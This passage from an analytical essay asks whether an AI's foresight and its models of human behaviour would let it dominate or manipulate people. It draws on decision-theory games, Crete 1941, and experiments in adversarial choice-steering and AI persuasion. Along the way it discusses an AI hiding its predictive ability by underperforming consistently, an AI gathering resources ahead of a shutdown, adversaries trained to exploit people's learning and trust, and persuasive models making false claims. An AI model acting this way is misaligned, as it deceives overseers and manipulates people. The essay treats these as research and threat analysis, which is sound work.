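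Foresight can also hurt an agent in games with no risk of a crash. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the human perfectly, but not vice versa. The human has heard that the AI is a powerful predictor, and therefore writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because any other number would earn it nothing.

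The human needs only modest confidence in the AI to do this. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, uses a smaller version of the game, in which the human asks for either $1 or $2 of a total of $3. Asking for $1 always pays $1, and asking for $2 pays 2*p* on average, where *p* is the chance that the AI predicts correctly, so the human should ask for $2 if *p* is more than half. One reader commented that a rock resting on the accelerator could beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. Either way, the rock wins only if the other driver can see that it won't swerve.

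Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, is a purer case. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Agents who reliably take only the closed box find $1 million in it.

In Gary Drescher's version, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands in general how the agent makes decisions. The agent runs its simulation and finds out whether the closed box is full. The contents now seem settled, and taking both boxes gives $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent has predicted everything correctly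 and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation and took only the closed box would have got $1 million.

In formal models of the problem, the outcome depends on what an agent can prove as well as on its computing power. An agent gets the million if it can prove that the predictor is reliable but cannot simulate it step by step, and $1,000 if it can do the simulation but its logic is too weak for the proof.

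These games require the weaker player to understand how the stronger one decides. People might understand that about an AI whose designers have published its decision rule. They would be much less sure about a system that had learned its behaviour in training, so betting that it would yield would be risky. In the game with numbers up to 10, suppose the human could safely get $5 by writing 5. Writing 9 is then better only if the AI is more than 5/9 (about 56%) likely to yield.

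### How a predictor can avoid the trap

The predictor's simplest reply is to keep its accuracy secret. In the version of Chicken where a crash is worth −10, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time but the opponent believes it is right only 60% of the time. The opponent then swerves, and the predictor averages 3.99, almost the best possible result.

An AI that wanted to hide its foresight would have to do so consistently. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and wants Bob to think it is low. If she shows the card whenever it is low, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. To keep high cards secret, she has to hide every card, including the low ones she would like to show. Similarly, an AI that performed badly only when someone was testing its foresight would reveal that it was hiding its ability. It would have to hold back in ordinary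 use too, and would lose some of the benefit of predicting well.

A superintelligent predictor could also commit itself in advance. Soares and Fallenstein favour agents that choose a general policy before they see their situation. They imagine a blackmailer who can perfectly predict a wealthy trading AI, and who has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. Once the virus is released, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an AI that decides case by case will pay. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. An AI whose policy is to refuse never faces the threat, because the blackmailer foresees that releasing the virus would only lose money.

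A predictor could adopt a similar policy of never yielding to people who exploit its foresight. In the number game, it might always write 5, and a human who knew this could get no more than $5. If the human did not know, both might end up with nothing. Such a policy also has another limit. *Embedded Agency* points out that acting as one's earlier self would have wished makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every possible situation.

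A third way out is to visibly give up predicting, which would return the driver to ordinary Chicken. If a crash is worth −10, that game has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight one time in 13 and averages about 2.9, compared with 2 for a perfect predictor whose skill everybody knows. Ordinary Chicken also has equilibria in which one driver always yields to the other, so how much a predictor loses through its foresight depends on which equilibrium the drivers would otherwise have played.

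An agent that can predict others may find it hard to convince them that it isn't doing so. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of two people who could start a business worth 100 to each of them. The second partner would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the first partner can simulate the second, the first can learn the password, steal the money and end up with 200. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so both are worse off than if neither could predict the other. A promise not to simulate the second partner would help them both, but the first partner would gain by breaking it.

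Brams suggests two more ways out of the paradox. In *Superior Beings*, he argues that in some games it is rational for a superior being to act arbitrarily, so that nobody can count on its response. He also proposes changing the rules to let players keep responding to each other after their first choices, so that a bold opening no longer settles the game. The rule change resolves the paradox in Chicken, but Brams found six games vulnerable to a second version of it.

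A superintelligence could probably use several of these methods, so the paradox is a weak reason to expect people to outwit it. But the paradox does show that more foresight isn't always better in a conflict. In Chicken, secrecy and commitment help the predictor by changing what the opponent expects, and a player who can commit credibly wins without predicting anything.

### When foresight becomes strategic advantage

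Premise 3 requires a superintelligence to win more than occasionally. A party with excellent forecasts would still need several other things to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world.

A superintelligence would need resources as well as foresight. In a simple model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, an army's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. An army with half as many soldiers as its enemy can win only if foresight makes each of them more than four times as effective as an enemy soldier. Foresight can also bring in resources over time, though AI traders have found that they soon run out of mistaken bets to exploit.

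Speed can be worth more than prediction. In matching pennies, a player can protect themselves against even the best predictor by tossing their coin. But an opponent who sees the coin land and still has time to place their own wins every round.

A party also needs a way to act on what it foresees, such as weapons, money, or people who will follow its instructions. And it needs opponents who cannot adapt. An army that discovers the enemy is reading its messages will change its codes. People who learned that an AI was predicting them could decide by coin toss, change their plans, or switch the AI off, so its advantage might last only until they noticed.

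If a party has enough of these other advantages, it can win with mediocre forecasts. This happened on Crete in 1941.

### Crete, 1941

On 20 May 1941, German airborne troops attacked Crete, which British, Commonwealth and Greek forces held under General Bernard Freyberg. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park had been reading the German air force's Enigma messages and had sent Freyberg the plan of attack. The defenders still lost the island within two weeks. The codebreaker Stuart Milner-Barry and his colleagues remembered Crete as "the greatest disappointment of the war", according to the historian Max Hastings, quoted in Milan (2016), *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete*.

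The military historian John Keegan made Crete one of the main cases in a book on what intelligence contributes to victory. The Global Factor's *Intelligence in War* (2021), a review of the book, summarizes his view that knowing an attack is coming doesn't guarantee protection and that only force really counts. Hastings argues, a little less severely, that decrypts could change the outcome only when the troops were strong and competent enough to exploit them. Two months before Crete, a few decrypts had helped the British fleet, which was strong enough to use them, win the Battle of Matapan.

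Historians disagree about why the defence of Crete failed. Ralph Bennett, who wrote some of the signals that Bletchley Park sent to Freyberg, says the course of the battle is clear and the dispute is about the intelligence and how people used it. One explanation is that the defenders were too weak. Many had just escaped from mainland Greece and were short of weapons, radios and transport. They had almost no air support, while the German air force controlled the sky.

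Another explanation is that Freyberg misread the warnings. London had told him to expect an attack from both the air and the sea. According to Friends of the Intelligence Corps Museum's *SIGINT successes and failures*, he assigned only eight guns to Maleme airfield, which the Germans captured, and placed others to meet a sea landing that never came. Curled Up With Good Book's *Intelligence in War*, another review of Keegan's book, also attributes the poor placement of his forces to misinterpretation.

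The Spectator (1991) published a defence of Freyberg based on secrecy rules. Commanders in the field could not act on decrypted messages unless another source confirmed them, in case the Germans realised that Britain had broken their codes. All intelligence about the German plan came from decrypts, so Freyberg's superior, General Wavell, had to forbid him to use it. If this is right, secrecy protected Britain's foresight for the rest of the war but made it much less useful on Crete. A superintelligence that hid its ability to predict people would face the same trade-off.

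The foresight had some value, since the Germans lost about 40% of their paratroopers and never again carried out an airborne assault on that scale. But the defenders still lost the island, even though they had read the German plan, which is better than a forecast. Crete is therefore good evidence that foresight alone isn't enough to win. It is weaker evidence about how often foresight decides the outcome, because Keegan picked the case to make a point and the result was close.

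A superintelligence might avoid some of the human failures on Crete. It would probably read the warnings more carefully than Freyberg did, and it could issue orders without waiting for a staff officer to fly in from Cairo. But current AI systems sometimes make a similar mistake. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tested a model called Jev on simple games against a rational opponent. Jev could often predict the opponent's move when asked, but it did not use the prediction when choosing its own move and played as if the opponent moved at random. In games where that assumption was misleading, Jev made the right choice 33% of the time. This rose to 94% when a program first prompted Jev for the prediction and then included the answer in the question. So a failure to use foresight may be quite easy to fix in an AI.

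Better judgment would not have given Freyberg more aircraft. Similarly, a superintelligence could foresee an attempt to shut it down but control nothing that could prevent it. Freyberg took command only three weeks before the attack, whereas a system that foresaw a conflict years ahead could use that time to gain money, allies and control of equipment. People would have the same years to notice and to decide how much to let it control.

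## Whether a model of human behaviour makes people steerable

An AI can also predict the behaviour of the people deciding how much control to give it. According to premise 4, a superintelligence could therefore manipulate them. Researchers have tested a small version of this step by building one system that predicts people's choices and a second that uses the predictions to influence those choices.

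### Predicting groups

AI systems are much better at predicting groups than individuals. The simplest group prediction task is to forecast how members will answer a question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that on new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the real results to match an AI model's forecast. The figure for an ordinary statistical model was 5.1%. The AI model also got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

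It is harder to forecast how reading a particular text will change people's answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a model could do this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments in which American researchers had measured such changes, and had GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, answer as a representative sample of Americans would, with and without each text. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as good a result as human forecasters achieved. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their results.

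Forecasts of experiments matter most for steering, because they are causal forecasts of what showing people a text would do.

However, language models tend to exaggerate these effects. Researchers often measure an effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' answers vary. Suppose a text raises the average answer on a seven-point scale from 4 to 4.5. If the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.33. If a model's simulated people answer nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same half-point increase gives a *d* of 1.67.

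Ye, Huo and colleagues tried to correct this with a model called Chiron, described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026). They trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, including made-up respondents whose answers varied as much as real people's. On 15 studies held out of training, Chiron predicted the direction of 38 out of 42 effects, while the other models they tested predicted 33 to 35. Its average error in *d* was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for three leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

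A general-purpose model that exaggerates the effects of ten messages may still rank them correctly, which is enough for someone who only needs to pick the most effective one. But a would-be manipulator who relied on the model would often expect a message to have far more influence than it did.

### Predicting one person

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to predict individual choices in psychology experiments. The researchers took Llama, Meta's open language model, and trained it further on descriptions of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. When tested on people whose data were not used in training, Centaur had an average logarithmic loss of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. That is like giving the choice a person actually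 made a probability of 64% instead of 57%.

Centaur also did better than the specialised models when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option game. On logic problems, which it had not been trained on, its loss was 1.65. This was better than Llama's 1.92 but corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for the answers people gave.

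In most of these tests, Centaur was given the person's actual choices up to that point. A loss of 0.44 per choice adds up to 4.4 over ten choices, so Centaur would typically give the person's exact sequence a probability of about 1.2%. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the model receives its own earlier choices instead of the person's, so its mistakes can build up. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations on three tasks. In one of them, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Centaur can therefore simulate a believable participant without being able to predict what a particular participant will do ten choices later.

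Chiron correctly predicted individuals' answers to questionnaires and similar questions 50.4% of the time, averaged over 29 areas, compared with 39% to 42% for the three general-purpose models. It was right 39.1% of the time in four areas that Ye and colleagues had left out of its prediction training.

"Digital twins" are a more ambitious attempt to model individuals. A researcher gives a language model a long record of one person's answers and asks it to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They also tried giving the model less information. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and the third column converts it to a scale from 1 to 7.

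| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average error on a 1–7 scale | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.51 points | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 points | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.60 points | 0.08 |
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 2.23 points | 0.00 |

The hundreds of extra answers made almost no difference to accuracy. They helped the model rank people against each other, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variation between them. The twins also estimated averages poorly. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging all the twins gave about as good an estimate as averaging ten real people.

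Earlier studies had reported much more impressive figures. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset that Peng and colleagues used, gives its twins a score of 87%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that people do not answer the same question the same way every time, so researchers divide the twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, often two weeks later. On the accuracy measure used in the table, which gives partial credit for near misses, the twins in *Twin-2K-500* scored about 72%, and people scored about 82% when reproducing their own answers.

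The adjustment is fair, since nobody should expect a twin to match a person's answers better than the person does when asked again. But if 80% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time without using any information about the individual.

Steering a population doesn't require accurate predictions about individuals. If making an option the default on a form raises its acceptance rate by two percentage points, then when a million people get the form, about 20,000 more of them will accept the option, even if nobody can tell which ones.

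### Training a system to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a model of human choice to influence people's choices. In their main experiment, a person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face after a choice means a reward of one cent, and a sad face means no reward. A hidden system must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 rounds, and it times them to try to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The person never finds out what the square they didn't choose would have paid.

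Dezfouli and colleagues built this system, which they call an adversary, in three steps.

1. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards. The data came from 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. The network sums up a person's history in an internal state, which in this case was a list of only ten numbers.
2. They stopped training the network and let the adversary practise on it. Before each round, the adversary saw the network's internal state and put a reward on the target, on the other square, on both or on neither. It scored a point whenever the network chose the target, and reinforcement learning gradually improved its decisions.
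3. They let the adversary play against 157 new people. The network no longer chose anything. It only followed each person's choices, so that its internal state gave the adversary an up-to-date summary of that person.

The new people chose the target 70% of the time, more than twice as often as the other square.

The adversary achieved this mainly by placing rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of choosing the target in 50 of the 100 rounds and a 50% chance in the rest. If the adversary puts all 50 rewards in the rounds where the target is the likely choice, the person will find, on average, 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards and 2.5 of the other square's 25. The target will seem to produce a reward 32% of the time and the other square 8%, although each carries a reward in 25% of rounds. It is reasonable for the person to prefer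 the target given this misleading evidence. This counts as manipulation because the adversary exploits the way people learn.

The adversary also adapted to habits. Some simulated players tried the other square once, found no reward and went straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square one round after they had left it.

### Why steering worked better in simulation

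The adversary had achieved 76.4% against the neural network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the 157 people may have differed from the 484 whose choices trained the network. They also warn that, more generally, an adversary pushes people into situations that rarely came up in the original data, where the network's predictions may be poor.

Searching for the best strategy makes the second problem worse, because it favours strategies whose effects the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 strategies would each achieve 60% with real people, but the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The strategy that looks best will appear to achieve about 70%, but it will still achieve 60%.

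The adversary still kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance (20 of 26.4 percentage points) when it faced people instead of the network. An adversary keeps much less of its advantage when the model has not learned from human behaviour. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* tested people on pictures with tiny changes designed to make image-recognition networks misclassify them. In one experiment, such changes swayed a network's choice between two answers 85% of the time, but people's choices only 52% of the time, barely above chance.

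A model of human behaviour can be wrong in many ways and still be useful for steering people, if it is right about the behaviour that the adversary exploits. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found something similar in research on theories of the mind. AI agents started from standard theories and developed new ones by experimenting on Centaur, whose choices differ from people's in places. The new theories still predicted real people better than the standard ones did. The agents used Centaur's simulated choices to decide between rival theories and revise the weaker one, so Centaur had to be accurate only in the respects that those comparisons relied on. Its errors could have led the agents to theories that fit Centaur but not people, but the theories' success with real people indicates that this did not happen.

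An adversary does badly against a kind of learner it wasn't trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates each option's value from past rewards and favours the better one. This adversary got the Q-learning programs to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network trained on people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on people got the Q-learning programs to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

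They also propose reducing the gap between simulation and reality by adding the new people's choices to the data, retraining both systems and trying again. A system that could keep experimenting on people would therefore depend less on how good its first model was.

### Making people slip up, and winning their trust

In a second experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues showed people 350 shapes. People had to press a key for nine shapes out of ten and do nothing for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how each person was doing. After training on data from 770 people, it put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out, because a cluster would have made people more careful. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order.

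The 23% increase amounts to two extra mistakes, in a task that gives an adversary few ways to influence people. The adversary also didn't need to predict what any individual would do, because everyone faced an order that exploited an average tendency.

The third experiment was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can hand some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The network learned from 232 people who had faced a trustee that repaid random amounts. These people usually invested more after a generous repayment.

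Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It played against 209 people and earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

They trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the investor hands over *x* units and gets *r* back, the investor ends the round with 20 − *x* + *r* and the trustee with 3*x* − *r*. These are equal when

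*r* = 2*x* − 10,

so no repayment can make the round fair unless the investor hands over at least 5 units. The adversary therefore had to win people's trust first. It made large early repayments to get them to invest more, then adjusted its repayments to even out the earnings. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either of the other trustees.

The two adversaries used the same network and training method, and differed only in the goal the researchers gave them. The argument for danger again needs a premise about goals, which it leaves out.

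### Models against intuition

Training a neural network may not be the best way to steer people. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein invited researchers to compete at influencing people's choices in the two-option game that Dezfouli and colleagues later used. They wanted to find out whether mathematical models of choice or psychological know-how works better. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each player. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to try on people, but a designer with a good model can search them by computer.

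Dan and Loewenstein first steered simulated Q-learners to show what to expect. An intuitive schedule puts the target option's rewards at the beginning and the other option's rewards at the end.

| Method of designing the rewards | Share of choices for the target |
|---|---|
| Intuition | 55% |
| Correct model, fixed schedule | 64% |
| Correct model, adapting to the player | 70% |
| Wrong model, fixed schedule | 53% |
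| Wrong model, adapting to the player | 52% |

A precise but wrong model was therefore slightly worse than common sense.

More than 3,000 people took part in the real competition. The organisers' report, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that the approach based on mathematical models worked best. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as repeating one's last choice, following trends and exploring. That schedule clearly beat those built on Q-learning or intuition alone.

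Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), who entered the competition, give a different account in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They report that their adaptive program RaCaS, which contained no mathematical model of choice, got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, more than any other entry, fixed or adaptive. The two accounts are compatible if the model-based winner was the best of the fixed schedules. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' figures imply that the best fixed schedule got people to choose the target about 65% of the time.

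The idea for RaCaS came from watching people play. *Behind RaCaS*, the entrants' account, reports that colleagues who tested early versions kept saying they had worked out the logic. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem, then PhD students, guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern. RaCaS rewards every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tries the other option, the pattern pauses until they return to the target. The program hides most of the other option's rewards by placing them in rounds when it also rewards the target, and leaves the rest until the end.

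The 262 people who played against RaCaS won about 25 cents each, the same as they would have won on average by tossing a coin. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won about 28 cents.

These results are evidence against a simple link between prediction and influence. The organisers suggest judging models by how well they steer people rather than by how well they fit past choices, which would be pointless if the two tests always gave the same result. CATIE's success shows that a good model can help to steer people. But RaCaS did about as well as the neural network that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained on 484 people, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

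It is also unclear how much a better model could help. Dan and Loewenstein knew exactly how their simulated Q-learners made decisions, yet steered them to the target only 70% of the time. The adversary had just 25 rewards to place on each side, which may limit how far it can steer choices, however well it predicts them.

### Who resists

People varied widely around the 70% average. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed steering in the two-option game and the key-pressing task using even smaller networks, with only four internal numbers. In such a network, one can calculate the resting point where a player's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening, such as a choice going unrewarded. The paper found that an adversary moves these resting points. After unrewarded choices, the resting point shifted from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, equivalent to choosing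 an option 75% of the time instead of 44%.

They also report that a player's resting point before any steering predicts how susceptible that player will be, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of players resisted, and they had started out close to indifferent between the options. If this holds up, an adversary could pick out the easiest targets in advance.

The correlation may be less useful than it sounds. Its slope was −0.86, so a player who started one unit lower than another was 0.86 units more susceptible. If susceptibility here means the distance a player moved, the first player would finish only 0.14 units lower than the second. Nearly everyone would then finish in about the same place, and the starting point would mainly predict how far they had to move to get there. A stronger test would be to predict which new players are likely to resist, then try to steer them.

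George and colleagues want to use the method to protect people. An auditor could fit a small network to the records of an app's users and look for resting points outside the range that occurs naturally. This comparison matters because people can repeatedly choose one option without having been manipulated. Lebovich, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability and robustness of idiosyncratic choice bias* that individuals often favour one option even when the feedback does not favour it.

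### From the laboratory to ordinary life

In all these experiments, the adversary had control that few people or systems have in ordinary life. In the two-option game, it decided every reward, and the player could not consult anyone else or look for a third option. An employer or an app controls some of the rewards in a person's life, but friends, rivals and the person's own plans affect the rest. A system that could steer one decision in five as well as the adversary did, and had no effect on the others, would raise the overall share of choices it wanted from 50% to 54%.

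Attempts to influence people in everyday settings have had weaker results. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. After correcting for the tendency to publish only successes, the analysis found an average effect of *d* = 0.04, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. This doesn't show what a superintelligence could do, because most nudges don't adapt to the individual. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also think RaCaS could be improved, because they chose many of its details arbitrarily.

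The stakes were also tiny. Players in these games received 40 cents for taking part, and a typical RaCaS player could have won about three cents more by dividing their choices evenly. People may think harder about a job or a mortgage, but many low-stakes choices, such as what to read each evening, matter when added together.

The games also lasted only 100 choices. RaCaS's influence grew during most of the session, so a longer game might have strengthened it. But a longer game would also have given players more chances to find the hidden rewards. The results also don't show whether a preference for one square would last until the next day.

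The biggest uncertainty is how people would behave if they knew a system was modelling them. The competition's players did not know anyone was trying to influence them. They could have defended themselves by tossing a coin, as in matching pennies. They would then have chosen the target about half the time, whatever the adversary did, and collected about 25 rewards, as many as RaCaS's players won without the coin. A player who knew how RaCaS worked could have done better by switching near the end to the other option, where the leftover rewards were.

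An adversary could respond by training on people who know about it, and those people could change their behaviour again. A superintelligence would probably adapt faster than people would. But people can also refuse to play, an option none of these adversaries had to deal with.

The experiments therefore support a limited version of premise 4. A system that predicts people fairly well and controls what they experience can shift their choices substantially without their noticing. The experiments give much less support to the idea that better prediction would give a system control over what people experience. Influencing someone through conversation requires less control over their surroundings, because an argument can affect decisions that the speaker has no part in.

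### Steering towards one's own goals

The same methods can help people do what they want. Dan and Loewenstein give the example of a seminar with a different guest each week. An organiser who knows which speakers are most interesting could use a model of how students respond to spread those speakers over the year so that attendance stays high. The fair trustee is a similar case, though the players had not asked for it.

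Suppose someone wants to practise Spanish every day and has 25 small treats to give herself over the next 100 days. She could ask an AI to time them so that she practises as often as possible. It might use much the same algorithm as the adversary, but she would have chosen the target and could stop whenever she liked. Unlike the players in the competition, she would also know what the system was doing, and the experiments don't show whether the timing would still work if she knew.

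Much would depend on who else could use her data. Ye and colleagues warn that a model like Chiron, which infers people's traits and predicts how they will respond to different wordings, could help someone manipulate them. They want personalised AI systems that use such models to have human oversight and safeguards against manipulative steering. Here, the safeguard would have to stop the app's owner from using the model to get her to buy more lessons instead of to practise Spanish.

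## How much persuasion by AI depends on predicting the individual

An AI might persuade people by predicting how each person will react and choosing its words accordingly, as premise 4 suggests. It might also use arguments that work on almost everyone, and most of the evidence so far supports this second explanation.

### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, including by misrepresenting the facts. By this definition, deliberately giving someone a false belief is manipulation, even if the message looks like an ordinary argument.

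A persuader's honesty has little to do with how well it knows its audience. A doctor who knows that a patient loves hiking can truthfully tell her that an operation would let her hike again, while a scammer can send the same false warning about a bank account to a million strangers.

### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

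The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They told the model how the person had rated the statement and why. They trained models on past conversations together with these details and nine further facts, such as age and party. They also trained a separate model to choose replies using all of this information. On average, personal data added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes made a bigger difference:

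| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing among an open model's draft replies by predicted effect | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, so personal data increased it by only about 5%.

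Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two strategies that rely on understanding the listener did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. These were moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But another model was no more persuasive when told to make things up, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

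*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Some debaters returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points afterwards.

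The AI's lead over human persuaders disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. If it had been winning by understanding people better, it should have kept some of its lead, although short messages also leave less room to use that understanding. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

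In an experiment by Argyle et al. (2025), neither tailoring a message to the reader nor turning it into a chat persuaded people much more than a single generic message. Every version used the same basic facts and claims, and opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The results are compatible if conversation helps mainly by letting the AI make more claims.

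An AI that persuades in this way could be dangerous without predicting anyone in particular. It could also mislead people without their noticing. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

### Predicting the next reply

Prediction did help in one part of the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from what both sides had written so far, how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The system that steered choices through rewards also used a model of people's reactions to choose its next action.

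It made open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but leading commercial models gained only about 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. The open models also made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the open models' gain, so the system may have been choosing better arguments as well as more of them. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing different instructions given to the models.

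An AI can also learn more about someone from a conversation than from a profile. If a person objects to the cost of a policy, the AI learns of a concern that it might not have inferred from their age and party. An AI without personal data can therefore still adapt to the individual, and the 0.43 points measure only the added effect of having that data.

### Why studies of personal data disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who lacked these facts, GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after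 the debate by 81.2%. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily have been chance.

Testing whether the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing its two versions directly. The odds were 1.812/1.219 = 1.49 times as high with the facts as without them, a difference the original paper reported as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase. They now advise caution in attributing the difference to the personal data. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to settle the question.

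The study also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not overwhelm its opponent with a large number of claims. Personal details might help more under such a limit, because the model has to choose its few arguments carefully.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar problem in research on voters by Lin and colleagues. In three experiments, chatbots tailored their answers to participants' political preferences, and a later analysis identified tailoring as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received untailored answers, and the groups did not differ significantly.

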